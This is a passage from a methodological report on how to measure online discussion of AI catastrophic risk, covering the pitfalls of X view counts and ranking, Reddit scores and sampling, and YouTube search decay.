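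X counts video views separately and more strictly. According to Emplifi, a social media analytics company, a view counts only if at least half of the video stays on screen for two seconds. X also pools a video's views across all the posts that contain it, so adding up the video views of ten posts with the same clip would count each view ten times.

Twitter began showing view counts publicly on 22 December 2022, about three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Posts made before view counts launched generally have no public count, and neither do posts in Communities, X's groups for particular subjects. View counts therefore can't supplement the Twitter series that end in 2022 or earlier.

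X has narrowed its definition of a view since the launch. Twitter's original definition, quoted by ThePrint, included views of tweets embedded in news articles. By December 2023, the definition on the help page covered only views by people logged into X, according to a user's note preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023). By April 2024, X had also stopped counting views of embedded posts. A series of view counts that starts in early 2023 therefore contains a break that is hard to date. The change would lower the totals most for posts that news sites embed, which probably include many famous warnings about AI.

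View counts also include views that an advertiser paid for. X's API separates paid from unpaid views only for a customer's own posts, and only for 30 days after publication. An outsider who sees a sudden rise in a campaign group's views can't tell from the API whether the group bought advertising.

### Ranking, paid accounts and payments to creators

Views depend heavily on which posts X puts in its "For You" feed, which mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from strangers. In March 2023, Twitter described how this worked. For each request, the software picked about 1,500 candidates from hundreds of millions of tweets, on average half of them from accounts the user followed. A neural network then estimated how likely the user was to like, repost or reply to each one. The software multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results:

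score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics at New York University, reported a former Facebook data scientist's reading of the weights, in which a like was worth half a repost and a reply was worth 27 reposts. If a user had a 2 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.1 percent chance of replying, the like would add 0.01 to the score and the reply 0.027, even though the reply was 20 times less likely. A post that started an argument about extinction could therefore get more views than one that readers liked without replying.

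The published code did not fully show how the feed worked. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that Twitter had withheld the trained models and the data needed to reproduce them. According to Social Media Today, Twitter also said that some of the boosts people had found in the code were old and unused.

X published the code for a new system on 20 January 2026 and updated it in May. According to X (2026), a model based on Grok, xAI's language model, now predicts 15 actions, including blocking the author and reporting the post, both of which lower the post's score. The formula for the score is the same, but the description doesn't give the weights. According to PPC Land, the old system could spread a post gradually over many hours, whereas the new one reacts to engagement immediately. If so, a popular post may now get more of its views in the first day or two, and its 48-hour total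 would be higher than that of an equally popular post from 2024.

Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the new code less transparent than it seems. In earlier versions, readers could find a preference for Musk's posts in the code, but a preference that a model has learned from data is much harder to find.

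Paid accounts also complicate comparisons. CSMaP noted evidence in the 2023 code that Twitter favoured subscribers to Twitter Blue, its paid service, as Musk had already announced. The default settings multiplied the score of a subscriber's posts by four for followers and by two for everyone else. X says it has since removed all such hand-written features, though its software still looks up whether an author is verified. If more people who write about AI risk subscribed in 2023, their view counts could have risen without any change in readers' interest.

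In July 2023, X also began paying some subscribers a share of its advertising revenue. To qualify, they needed millions of views over three months. Payments at first depended on advertisements shown among the replies to their posts. From late 2024, they depended on engagement from other paying users. Both arrangements reward people for provoking reactions, which frightening claims about AI can do. The effect on AI-risk posts is difficult to estimate because X doesn't publish a list of the accounts it pays.

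### Hidden likes

On 12 June 2024, X stopped showing the public who had liked a post, a change it said would protect users' privacy, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk’s X will no longer let you see who ‘liked’* (2024). The number of likes remained public, and authors can still see who liked their posts.

Musk announced a "massive increase in likes" within hours of X's move to hide them. The chart he shared showed a peak of 22,000 likes a minute, while the week before they had hardly passed 18,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *X moves to hide post likes to ‘protect your privacy’*. That would be a rise of about a fifth, though a pop-up message about likes that X had just shown users may have prompted some of it.

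A much longer comparison, *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), found no such effect. It used 153,704 posts by 1,045 accounts, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. Likes for accounts that people might be embarrassed to be seen liking, such as those of politicians and extremists, did not rise relative to likes for actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers. On the embarrassing accounts alone, likes showed no detectable shift relative to reposts, which stayed public. The first test would miss a rise that affected every account equally, but the second should catch it unless reposts rose as well.

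The sample consists mostly of well-known accounts, so it is weaker evidence about posts by ordinary users or AI researchers. If an OpenAI employee liked a colleague's public criticism of the company in May 2024, everyone at work could see the like. Two years later, only the colleague who wrote the post could see it. Hiding likes might matter more for posts like these than it did for posts by members of Congress.

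Researchers also can no longer count how many different people liked at least one AI-risk post in a month because of the change. They can still count reposters, but the number of reposts may exceed the number of people because an account can repost the same post repeatedly. *Attentional DoS* (2026) found that users reposted the same post three or more times in only 0.20 percent of user-post pairs. But for 7,723 posts, repeats made up more than 90 percent of all reposts, and they typically came from a single account.

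### Three resignations compared

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article, compared the post's views with those of two earlier resignation posts. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had reached about 1 million in 48 hours.

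The view count on Coxon's post was still rising quickly. It reached nearly 76 million overnight, according to a Deadline report cited in ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, and passed 115 million on 9 September, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Lichtenberg's article came out early the next afternoon. Less than three hours later, another Fortune article, Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026), reported over 150 million views. The count had reached 169 million by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) by the blogger paddo.

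The other two totals cover different lengths of time. Leike's post had been collecting views for more than two years, while Sharma's figure was an early one. Forbes had reported about 1 million views by the afternoon of the day Sharma resigned, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Research Lead Resigns With Public Warning*, so the 48 hours Lichtenberg gave may have been less than one day. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* gives a later total of more than 7 million, which puts Sharma ahead of Leike instead of far behind.

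In the later totals, Coxon's post had about 24 times as many views as Sharma's and about 28 times as many as Leike's, compared with 100 times and about 16 times in Lichtenberg's figures. Coxon's post reached a much larger audience than either of the others, and no plausible correction for timing would reverse that. But the size of the gap depends heavily on when someone recorded the views.

The change in ranking most affects comparisons with Leike's post, which appeared under the older system. Sharma's and Coxon's posts are fairer to compare because both appeared after X had published the Grok-based code, although X updated the code between them. Even a perfectly matched pair of posts wouldn't show why one spread further. Lichtenberg points to growing hostility to data centres, paddo points to the Anthropic researchers who publicly agreed with Coxon, and some critics point to an organised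 campaign.

Researchers would get a better comparison by recording each post's views at the same ages, such as one day, two days and a week. *Shorter Is Different* (2024) did this for two Chinese video platforms, Kuaishou and Bilibili, by counting each video's views in its first seven days. On X, researchers have to save the figures when each post reaches those ages, because the site shows only the current total.

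### Views and people

Later in the article, Lichtenberg described Coxon's 100 million views as "over 100 million accounts on X" and said these accounts showed how acceptable talk of an AI apocalypse had become. According to another article, from Fortune (2026), Coxon's posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight". Neither claim follows from the view count, which includes repeat views. If the average viewer saw the post twice, 169 million views would mean 84.5 million accounts, but X doesn't publish the real average. The For You feed limits repeat views by filtering out posts that a user has already seen, but people can still add views by searching for the post or visiting its author's profile.

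Elsewhere in the article, Lichtenberg is more careful, warning that a cascade of attention can make agreement look more widespread than it is.

Coxon's announcement was a thread of seven posts, and the first post received the 169 million views. If the views of the other six were added, anyone who read the whole thread would be counted seven times. Neither figure includes people who read Coxon's words in a news article or a screenshot.

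Even the 169 million views of Coxon's post are a tiny part of what people see on X. In 2023, Twitter was sending more than 150 billion tweets to people's devices every day. If that figure still held in 2026, the post would account for about 0.02 percent of everything X displayed over those five days.

### Likes and reposts per view

Dividing likes by views roughly shows how often people reacted to a post when they saw it. A snapshot on the news site Digg lists 123 million views, 656,400 likes and 131,400 reposts for Coxon's post. That view count falls between those given by Axios and Forlini, so the snapshot probably dates from 9 or 10 September. Axios and Forlini don't give likes or reposts, but paddo's later figures are consistent with the snapshot.

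| Coxon's post | Views | Likes | Reposts | Likes per 1,000 views | Reposts per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digg snapshot | 123 million | 656,400 | 131,400 | 5.3 | 1.07 |
| 13 September | 169 million | 790,000 | 164,000 | 4.7 | 0.97 |
| Added in between | 46 million | 133,600 | 32,600 | 2.9 | 0.71 |

The last 46 million views brought likes at little more than half the earlier rate. The post may have spread to users who were less interested in AI. Some of the later views may also have come from people who had already liked the post and couldn't like it again. The totals aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

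Just after view counts launched, Musk said that people read tweets about 100 times more often than they liked them, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Twitter now publicly shows view counts next to tweets*. That is about 10 likes per 1,000 views, roughly twice the rate for Coxon's post. The difference does not show that readers found Coxon unconvincing, because the older figure covers all kinds of tweets and uses a different definition of a view, and posts that spread far beyond their usual audience may well have lower rates.

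The repost and view counts also have to come from the same moment. Lichtenberg reports about 5,000 reposts and 1 million views for Sharma's post, or 5 reposts per 1,000 views, nearly five times Coxon's rate. But if the post already had 7 million views when someone counted those reposts, the rate was 0.7 per 1,000, lower than Coxon's.

Comparing likes with reposts avoids the problem of what counts as a view. Coxon's post had about five likes for every repost. In Chuai and colleagues' data, the figure was 4.5 for politicians' posts, 5.6 for political influencers' and 19 for technology influencers'. Relative to likes, people reposted Coxon's post at a rate more typical of politics than of technology news. This comparison is only suggestive, because it sets one enormous post from 2026 against thousands from 2024, and people also repost things to criticise them. X's repost total excludes quote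 posts, in which users add their own comment.

### Why one post can dominate a total

Engagement is concentrated on a few posts as well as on a few accounts. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025), a survey of the research, reports this pattern for Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined 706 hateful tweets from a random sample and measured engagement in their first ten minutes. The top 11 percent of these tweets drew 80 percent of the engagement. About seven tweets drew roughly half, though a share based on so few tweets is imprecise. Video views are similarly concentrated on two Chinese platforms. The top 0.1 percent of videos drew 28.9 percent of all views on Bilibili and 58.8 percent on Kuaishou.

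A monthly total of views can therefore mostly reflect the month's biggest post. The following example is hypothetical except for the 169 million views of Coxon's post. September is identical to August apart from that post, and October has 50% more discussion than August.

| Measure of AI-risk posts | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 10,001 | 15,000 |
| Distinct authors | 6,000 | 6,001 | 9,000 |
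| Total views | 40 million | 209 million | 60 million |
| Median views per post | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Posts with over 100,000 views | 40 | 41 | 60 |

Total views rise fivefold in September and fall by 71 percent in October, while many more people start posting about the subject. The September total is accurate, because the audience for AI-risk posts was far larger that month. But it is a poor guide to how many people were writing about AI risk or how widely the 10,000 posts other than the largest one spread. Publishing the total with and without that post would make this clear.

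A viral post barely changes the median, the figure that half of the posts exceed. The median also doesn't reflect the growth in October, and it can give a false impression of decline. If thousands of newcomers with few followers joined the discussion, the median would fall even if no one else lost readers.

Counting posts above a threshold, such as 100,000 views, shows how often the subject reaches a large audience, and Coxon's post adds only one to the count. But the counts are so small that a rise from 41 posts to 60 is close to the limit of what chance alone could produce. The result also depends on the threshold, so researchers should choose it before looking at the data. If X changed its ranking to show popular posts to more people, more posts would pass the threshold even if interest in AI hadn't grown.

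Of these measures, the number of distinct authors best shows whether more people are joining the discussion, though an author with ten readers counts as much as one with ten million. A useful compromise is to count distinct authors with at least one post above the threshold, so that ten successful posts by one celebrity count only once.

### Follower counts

Follower counts change more slowly than views because people can keep following an account long after they lose interest in the post that drew them to it. Follower counts are therefore a poor measure of interest in a single week but may be useful over months.

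An analysis from late 2023 used Twitter follower counts to test the common complaint that talk of human extinction was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing. The author charted how many followers prominent critics of those present harms had gained since just before ChatGPT's release. Their follower growth didn't slow during the surge of interest in extinction in spring 2023, and it seemed to speed up. Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Emily M. Bender all had sudden jumps in followers around that time or soon after.

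This is weak evidence against the complaint, as the author acknowledged. Interest in AI of every kind was growing after ChatGPT's release, and these critics might have gained even more followers without the debate about extinction. Whittaker is also the president of the messaging service Signal, so some of the new followers may have cared more about privacy than AI. A comparison with researchers in other fields of computing would have helped separate these possibilities.

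Monthly follower gains are more informative than totals. If an account with 100,000 followers gains 2,000 one month and 4,000 the next, its total rises by only about 4 percent in the second month, but its monthly gain doubles. Gains can be misleading, though, because X sometimes removes large numbers of fake accounts at once.

Researchers also divide a post's views by its author's follower count. *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) did this to study how widely X displayed posts about the war in Ukraine and the 2024 US election. The same calculation could show whether an AI researcher's warning had spread beyond their followers. It's less suitable for comparing posts from different years, because the share of views from people who don't follow the author changes when X changes how it ranks posts. It also requires the author's follower count when the post was published, which researchers have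 to record themselves because X shows only the current count.

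## Posts and comments on Reddit

Reddit users partly sort their own posts by choosing a subreddit, such as r/technology, r/teenagers or r/AIDangers, whereas anyone counting AI-risk posts on X has to find them among posts about everything else. A user starts a discussion with a post, and others comment on the post or on each other's comments. Pew Research Center calls all the comments under a post the post's discussion thread.

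Most of the text on Reddit is in the comments. In *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) searched for AI terms in 80 communities used by artists and other creative people. They kept 122,506 posts and 1,554,368 comments, nearly 13 comments for every post. Comments are harder to search than posts because they depend on what came before. "Then we're all dead", written under a post about superintelligence, contains no search term. Counting every comment in the thread would catch it, but would also include off-topic comments, such as jokes about films.

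### Scores and removals

Users vote posts and comments up or down, and Reddit shows upvotes minus downvotes as a score. For example, five upvotes and three downvotes make a score of 2, according to Reddit's *JSON*, a guide to the data its API returns. The score doesn't show how many people voted. A post about extinction with 40 upvotes and no downvotes has the same score as one with 520 upvotes and 480 downvotes, although 25 times as many people voted on the second.

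Reddit also shows the proportion of votes that were upvotes, so researchers can estimate the total:

total votes = score / (2 × proportion of upvotes − 1)

For a score of 40 and a proportion of 0.52, the formula gives 1,000 votes. If Reddit has rounded the proportion to the nearest percentage point, the true total could be from 800 to about 1,330. The estimate is least accurate when votes are evenly divided, as they may well be on a subject as disputed as extinction.

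Reddit blurs its vote data to confuse spammers, which it calls fuzzing. It used to show upvotes and downvotes separately but changed both by the same amount, so the score stayed correct. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) reports that Reddit stopped showing the two totals in June 2014. In December 2016, Reddit recalculated old scores, many of which rose, and kept some slight fuzzing, according to The Verge Today's *Reddit upvote downvote scoring system recalculation* (2016). A series that mixes scores saved before and after that recalculation contains a break.

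Scores also depend on luck. For *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), researchers gave randomly chosen posts a single upvote or downvote, either immediately or up to an hour later, and checked the scores after four days. After excluding the top 1 percent of scores and subtracting their own votes, they found that upvoted posts scored significantly higher than untouched posts and downvoted posts significantly lower.

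One vote can matter because most scores are low. *When Visibility Outpaces Verification* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) studied two communities about AI agents, software that carries out tasks on its own. A score of 6 put a post in the top quarter on r/moltbook, and a score of 3 did so on r/openclaw. Some communities also hide comment scores at first, so data saved too early may lack them.

Removals affect post counts. In the second half of 2025, Reddit's users shared more than 2.2 billion posts and comments, and moderators and administrators removed more than 150 million of them, or about 7 percent. Removed comments still count towards the number shown on a post, although their text is gone. If a community's moderators started removing 25 percent of catastrophic-risk posts instead of 5 percent, the number remaining would fall by about a fifth, even if users wrote as many as before.

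Deleted accounts make it harder to count authors. When people delete their accounts, Reddit replaces their names with "[deleted]", and *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018) cites an estimate that about a quarter of comments were labeled this way. A researcher who downloads old discussions today can't tell whether ten such comments came from one person or ten. Older months have lost more names, so the number of distinct authors can appear to grow when it has not.

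### Choosing communities or searching the whole site

Counting posts in a few chosen communities is convenient because researchers can read enough of them to learn the local slang and can use the community's total number of posts as the denominator. But people also discuss AI in many communities that have nothing to do with technology. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026) found 5,126 posts about using AI for therapy or emotional support in 47 mental health communities, including nearly 500 in r/Anxiety and 392 in r/OCD. A count restricted to AI communities would miss all of these posts, along with any fears about AI that people share in mental health communities.

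The choice of communities also affects how positive or negative the results are. In *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023), negative comments about AI outnumbered positive ones in r/technology, r/Futurology, r/aiwars, r/artificial and r/slatestarcodex. A study of only those five would make Reddit seem more negative about AI than a study of a community for sharing AI art.

Searching all of Reddit avoids having to choose communities, but the results depend on the search terms, and Reddit's API has no complete search. Random sampling requires neither chosen communities nor search terms. Reddit numbers its posts and comments, so a researcher can pick numbers at random and request the matching items. The University of Maryland (2024) suggests sampling the same percentage of numbers from each period, so that comments people have since deleted still count towards the total.

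In late 2025, Reddit users were adding about 370 million posts and comments a month, so a 1 percent sample of a month at that rate would hold 3.7 million. If one item in 10,000 were about catastrophic risk (an invented figure), the sample would contain about 370 such items, with a sampling error of around 5 percent. Collecting the sample would take about six hours at Reddit's free limit of 100 requests a minute, with 100 items per request. Labelling it would cost about $1,700 at the price per post that Rowe and colleagues paid.

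Accuracy is the obstacle, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one irrelevant item in 1,000 would add about 3,700 false positives to the 370 real cases. Researchers would also need the thread around each comment to understand it, and Reddit would have to approve the project. *The anatomy of Reddit* warns that Reddit's numbering may have gaps for technical reasons. Unused numbers would look like deleted posts and make the total too high.

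### When a community grows

A growing community produces more posts of every kind, including worried ones. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example. The Drexel University team collected 1,944,899 posts from 39 communities about AI and related technology, published between ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 30 June 2025. Filtering by search terms and dropping removed, deleted and very short posts left 230,575. The monthly number of posts rose sharply from late 2024 and peaked in spring 2025.

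Five people labelled each of 2,690 posts as expressing trust in generative AI, distrust, both or neither. At least three of the five agreed on 2,227 posts, which Pessianzadeh and colleagues used to choose a model for labelling the full collection. They chose OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Trust appeared in 31 percent of posts, distrust in 26 percent, both in 1 percent and neither in 41 percent. Each month, trust mostly stayed between 30 and 35 percent and distrust between 20 and 30 percent.

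Most of the steep rise in the number of distrustful posts into 2025 came from more people posting about AI in those communities, as the shares show. A campaigner could still present a chart of the counts as mounting alarm. The distrust was also mostly about whether the products work. Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?* quotes the lead author, Aria Pessianzadeh, saying that people mainly asked whether AI was accurate and whether they could rely on it.

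The opposite can happen when a community shrinks. Zhu (2026), in *AI Is Turning Too Human*, searched every post on r/teenagers from January 2023 to July 2026 for AI terms:

| r/teenagers | 2023 to 2025 | January to July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts per month | about 60,000 | about 39,800 | −34% |
| Posts matching AI terms per month | 259 | 430 | +66% |
| AI posts as a share of all posts | 0.43% | 1.08% | +150% |

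Teenagers' posts about AI rose in 2026, both in number and as a share of all posts in the community. The share grew more than twice as fast as the number because the number of other posts fell. Zhu warns that gaps in the historical data may affect how many posts were found in different periods. If the 2026 files are missing posts on all subjects, total posts fell less than the data suggest and AI posts rose more.

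Shares don't correct for people moving between communities. Suppose users publish 300 AI-risk posts a month in r/technology and 100 in a community about AI. A year later, they publish 150 and 250. The total is still 400, but a study of the AI community alone would report a rise of 150 percent. Pessianzadeh and colleagues chose communities that were active throughout their period, which stops a new community from creating a sudden jump but leaves out discussion that moved to newer ones. Adding every new community as it appears can instead count discussion that has only moved as new. Checking whether a community's new authors used to write about AI risk elsewhere on Reddit would help separate movement from growth.

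### AI forums, workplaces and artists

The longest study of AI communities on Reddit is *Topics, Temporal Patterns, and Network Characteristics of AI-Related Discourse on Reddit* (Yang, Han and Diesner, 2025), which covers 26 communities from 2005, when Reddit launched, to early 2023. The researchers used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together, and sorted the topics by how they changed over time. Self-driving was vanishing as a topic, the metaverse had appeared and then faded, and the replacement of workers was emerging. A topic they named "Civilization and AI" was resurgent, meaning it had faded and then returned.

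That last topic probably contains some discussion of extinction, but it is too broad to show how much. Comparing only two dates can mislead, because a topic that fades and returns, as this one did, can seem to have risen, fallen or stayed the same depending on the years chosen. Most of the emerging and resurgent topics also came with discussion that was deeper, more widely spread or more divisive, so they may matter more than their number of posts suggests.

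*AI as a threat?* (2025) examined discussion from 2009 to 2024 in 72 forums outside the AI communities, for occupations ranging from actuaries to firefighters. Many people worried about losing their jobs while increasingly using AI at work. Those whose work relied on mathematics and problem-solving expressed less concern about being replaced, and those in teaching and sales talked more about how to apply AI.

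Using the synthetic control method, the study also found that ChatGPT's release changed the discussion. This method combines several comparison groups into an artificial one that closely matches the affected group before an event, then measures how far the two diverge afterwards. It is hard to find forums that ChatGPT did not affect. If firefighters also began to discuss it, using them as a comparison for a more exposed occupation would make the effect look too small. Still, interest in AI doesn't make a forum for accountants grow, so occupational forums are better than AI forums for detecting a change in concern. But they cover job loss, so the results can't be used to measure concern about catastrophic risk.

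Liu and colleagues studied 80 creative communities from April 2022, when OpenAI announced its image generator DALL·E 2, to February 2025. They read 900 conversations closely and classified all 122,506, of which 112,735 were relevant. Artists mostly discussed how to get good results from AI tools. Discussion of ethics and AI's capabilities surged only around high-profile events. If discussion of catastrophic risk on Reddit follows the same pattern, the results of a short study will depend heavily on what was in the news at the time.

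### Two communities about harm

r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction exist to discuss harm from AI, so nearly everything in them is an AI-risk post. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from the two between 2023 and 2025 and used language models to sort them into 14 themes. Addiction, relapse, coping and harm to mental health together accounted for 38.6 percent. The theme "Alignment, Existential and Agentic Risks" had 146 posts, or 12.3 percent.

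The 12.3 percent is a share of the 1,185 posts listed under the 14 themes, which are less than half of the 2,428 collected. The paper doesn't explain what happened to the other 1,243. As a share of all the posts, the theme would be 6 percent. Both figures also depend on how many posts came from each community. Combining r/AIDangers with a larger sample from r/ChatbotAddiction would lower the share even if people were just as worried about extinction.

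The study shows that some people on Reddit find the subject frightening. Fear was highest in two groups of themes, one on existential risk and privacy and the other on technical safety and governance. Posts about addiction had more sadness and disgust. One younger user described panicking about the future after reading what experts say about extinction. But 146 posts over up to three years is only about four a month, and chance alone would move a monthly count that small by about half in either direction.

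### A month of posts about AI safety

An exploratory analysis from early 2026 searched all of Reddit for 40 terms, including "AI safety", "AI alignment", "EU AI Act", "red teaming LLM" and "AI replace jobs", and collected 7,178 posts dated from 29 January to 1 March. Manually removing off-topic communities left 6,374 posts.

Software then turned each post into an embedding, reduced the embedding to ten numbers, and grouped posts with similar numbers. The author reviewed the groups by hand and found 23 that made sense as subjects. They included job loss, regulation, distrust of particular AI companies, fake content, technical safety, business use, and philosophical debates about alignment and whether AI could be a person. The largest group contained about 10 percent of the posts. The author concluded that "AI safety" on Reddit is several overlapping conversations more than a single debate.

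A separate classifier rated each post's tone. The most negative groups of posts were about job replacement, floods of AI-generated content, broken trust in AI companies, misuse in schools and the displacement of artists. Posts about regulation, business adoption and national progress in AI were close to neutral or slightly positive. The author also labelled how each group framed its subject. Two groups were about AI and work, for example, but one expressed fear of mass replacement and the other contained complaints about CVs and hiring. The author then compared these labels with those a language model had produced independently and resolved the differences.

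The author inferred from the tone ratings that Reddit users' most salient concerns were immediate and practical rather than primarily existential. That may be true, but the analysis can't establish it, because negative tone is a poor measure of concern. A student furious about being falsely accused of cheating will usually sound more negative than someone calmly arguing that AI could kill everyone. Zhu and colleagues measured emotions separately and found high fear in the themes that included existential risk. A single scale from negative to positive could easily miss that fear.

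The sizes of the groups also do not show how common each subject is on Reddit, because they depend on the search terms. If ten terms concern jobs, two concern extinction and each finds 150 different posts, the sample will hold 1,500 posts about jobs and 300 about extinction. The 10 percent figure for the largest group therefore does not mean that 10 percent of Reddit's AI-risk posts are on that subject. Unusual arguments about extinction may also have fallen outside every group.

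Sample size is the smallest of these problems. If 5 percent of the 6,374 posts were about extinction, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence would be only about half a percentage point either way. The sample could support a decent estimate of extinction's share of posts matching those 40 terms in February 2026, if someone labelled which posts were about extinction. It couldn't show whether that share was rising, and February was not a neutral month, because Mrinank Sharma publicly resigned from Anthropic then. Searching for the same 40 terms every month would begin to separate the effects of such events from a trend.

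### Data sources and monthly counts

Research on Reddit posts continued after Reddit restricted access to its data in 2023, but the data now come from a wider mix of sources. Yang and colleagues' data end before the restriction. Pessianzadeh and colleagues combined Pushshift with its volunteer successor, Arctic Shift. Zhu cites Academic Torrents, a service for sharing large files, as the source of the r/teenagers posts. For the two communities about harm, Zhu and colleagues cite an archive whose title gives September 2023 as its end date, so their posts from 2024 and 2025 must have come from somewhere else. The data from the occupational forums run to the end of 2024 and most likely came from an archive or Reddit's own research programme, because the API returns only about 1,000 recent posts per community.

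Liu and colleagues used that programme, Reddit for Researchers. When they collected their data, the programme's records ended at February 2025, and their paper appeared in April 2026, so even official access didn't provide an up-to-date series. Shi and DiFranzo used the ordinary API to collect posts from 1 January to 6 February 2026, which worked because their two communities had only 865 discussions in total. The 40-term analysis relied on searches of the whole site.

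None of these studies provides a repeatable monthly count of catastrophic-risk posts. The table lists the closest category in each.

| Study | Communities | Period | Closest category to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 26 about AI | 2005 to early 2023 | "Civilization and AI" |
| *AI as a threat?* | 72 for occupations | 2009 to 2024 | Job loss |
| Pessianzadeh and colleagues | 39 about AI and technology | November 2022 to June 2025 | Belief that AI has harmful intent |
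| Liu and colleagues | 80 for creative work | April 2022 to February 2025 | Ethics |
| Zhu and colleagues | r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction | 2023 to 2025 | "Alignment, Existential and Agentic Risks" |
| Zhu | r/teenagers | January 2023 to July 2026 | Future opportunities and human roles |
| 40-term analysis | Whole site | 29 January to 1 March 2026 | Alignment and AI personhood |

It would be hard to count posts about AI risk using existing labels. In Pessianzadeh and colleagues' hand-labelled sample, 60 posts counted as expressing a belief in AI's harmful intent if a majority of labellers had to agree, and 332 if one was enough. This category also misses people who fear that AI will cause catastrophe without intending harm. A post that calls AI dangerous because it is so capable might even be labelled as trust, since the researchers treat belief in AI's competence as a form of trust.

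Zhu's method is the easiest to adapt. Zhu counted all posts in the community over more than three years and published the search terms. A researcher could replace the AI terms with a list for catastrophic risk, add a classifier and run both on the archived files for several large communities. The researcher would need to run new tests of the search's accuracy, because Zhu measured its precision (91.5 percent) and recall (85.5 percent) on the same 297 posts from June 2025 that were used to refine the terms.

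Baker and Kadiyala (2026) offer software that could continue such a series by collecting Reddit posts and moderators' actions through the official API as they happen. They describe it as the only general tool that does this over long periods within Reddit's rules. It can't recover data from earlier months, but its record of removals could show whether posts about catastrophic risk fell because users lost interest or because moderators took them down.

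## Videos, views and comments on YouTube

YouTube's API is still free, but a new user can make only 100 search requests a day. Each request returns one page of up to 50 videos, and a search returns at most 500, so the daily allowance covers ten full searches.

Researchers get around the 500-video cap by searching for each day's videos separately. For a 30-day month, one search term can take up to 300 requests, or three days' quota. Twenty terms could take 60 days, which is too slow to keep up with new videos. YouTube's researcher programme offers approved academics a larger quota.

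### What searches miss

Searches find far fewer videos once the videos are a few weeks old. For *Forgetful by Design?*, Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025) ran 11 searches every week for six months, on subjects from obesity to the war in Ukraine. For two subjects with many videos, they found around 450 videos from each of the latest 20 days, around 130 from each of the 40 days before that, and about 20 or fewer from each earlier day. Most of the videos missing from the results were still on YouTube.

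At those rates, a subject on which people published the same number of videos every day would seem to have about 10,300 videos in the latest 30 days but only 600 in a month that ended 60 days ago. A researcher who collected a year of AI-risk videos in a single search could therefore wrongly report a seventeenfold rise. The drop was smaller for less popular subjects, and three searches sorted by date showed little or none.

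The day after the European Parliament elections of June 2024, a YouTube search found 8,354 videos from the previous month. The same search 20 weeks later found 610. Most of the original 8,354 were unrelated to the search, but the number with search terms in their titles, descriptions or tags also fell, from 2,105 to 485. Popular videos disappeared from the results too, including about half of the ten most viewed.

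The results also depend on how they are sorted. Over the whole study, the API's default sort by relevance returned 72,767 videos for the election search, but only 17 percent of them had matching words. Sorting by date returned 8,933 videos, of which 58 percent matched. Sorting by relevance still found more than twice as many matching videos, so Rieder and colleagues generally recommend using it and then filtering the results.

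With older subjects, the number of results is steadier, but the videos keep changing. Every five days for 12 weeks, Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, repeated identical searches about six past events, such as the Brexit referendum and the discovery of the Higgs boson. For the least stable subjects, the first and last sets of results shared about 46 percent of their videos. Deletion can't explain this, because later searches also found old videos that earlier ones had missed. The cap can't explain it either, because no search came close to it.

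Efstratiou found an average of roughly 500 to 740 videos for each event, although YouTube's estimates of the matching videos from all dates ranged from about 40,000 for the Higgs boson to nearly a million for the football World Cup. If YouTube's API returns a similar number of old videos however many exist, a count of old AI-risk videos could stay level while the true number doubled.

Repeating a search finds more videos. Rieder and colleagues searched ten times in a row for ChatGPT videos from a single day and found 773, up from 456 in the first search. For a monthly series, a researcher could search for each week's videos as soon as the week ended and repeat every search the same number of times, though it is too late to do this for 2023. The counts would still be incomplete, but the age of the videos would no longer create a false rise.

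### Channels and comments

Requests for a named channel or video are much more reliable than searches. Most use one unit from a separate allowance of 10,000 a day, so Efstratiou advises choosing channels and requesting their complete lists of uploads. *TubeCensus* (2026), a census of YouTube channels and their subscriber counts over time, could help researchers choose them. But like a fixed list of subreddits, a fixed list of AI channels misses new ones. It also misses comedians and news programmes that cover extinction risk from AI only once but reach more people than any channel on the list.

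The API also returned nearly all the comments under a given video. For videos that appeared in both the first and last of Efstratiou's collections, the comments were almost identical. Comments are dated, so a researcher can still count how many people commented on a video in May 2023, except those whose comments have since disappeared. A burst of new comments under an old interview suggests that it has found another audience. Dislike counts are harder to replace, because YouTube made them private in December 2021. A video warning about extinction can therefore show thousands of likes but no public dislike count.

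### When people watched

The API gives a video's total views up to the moment of the request, with no history. A video from 2023 with a million views may have received nearly all of them in its first week or half of them last month. Researchers can find out only by saving the total regularly and subtracting each figure from the next, as in this invented example:

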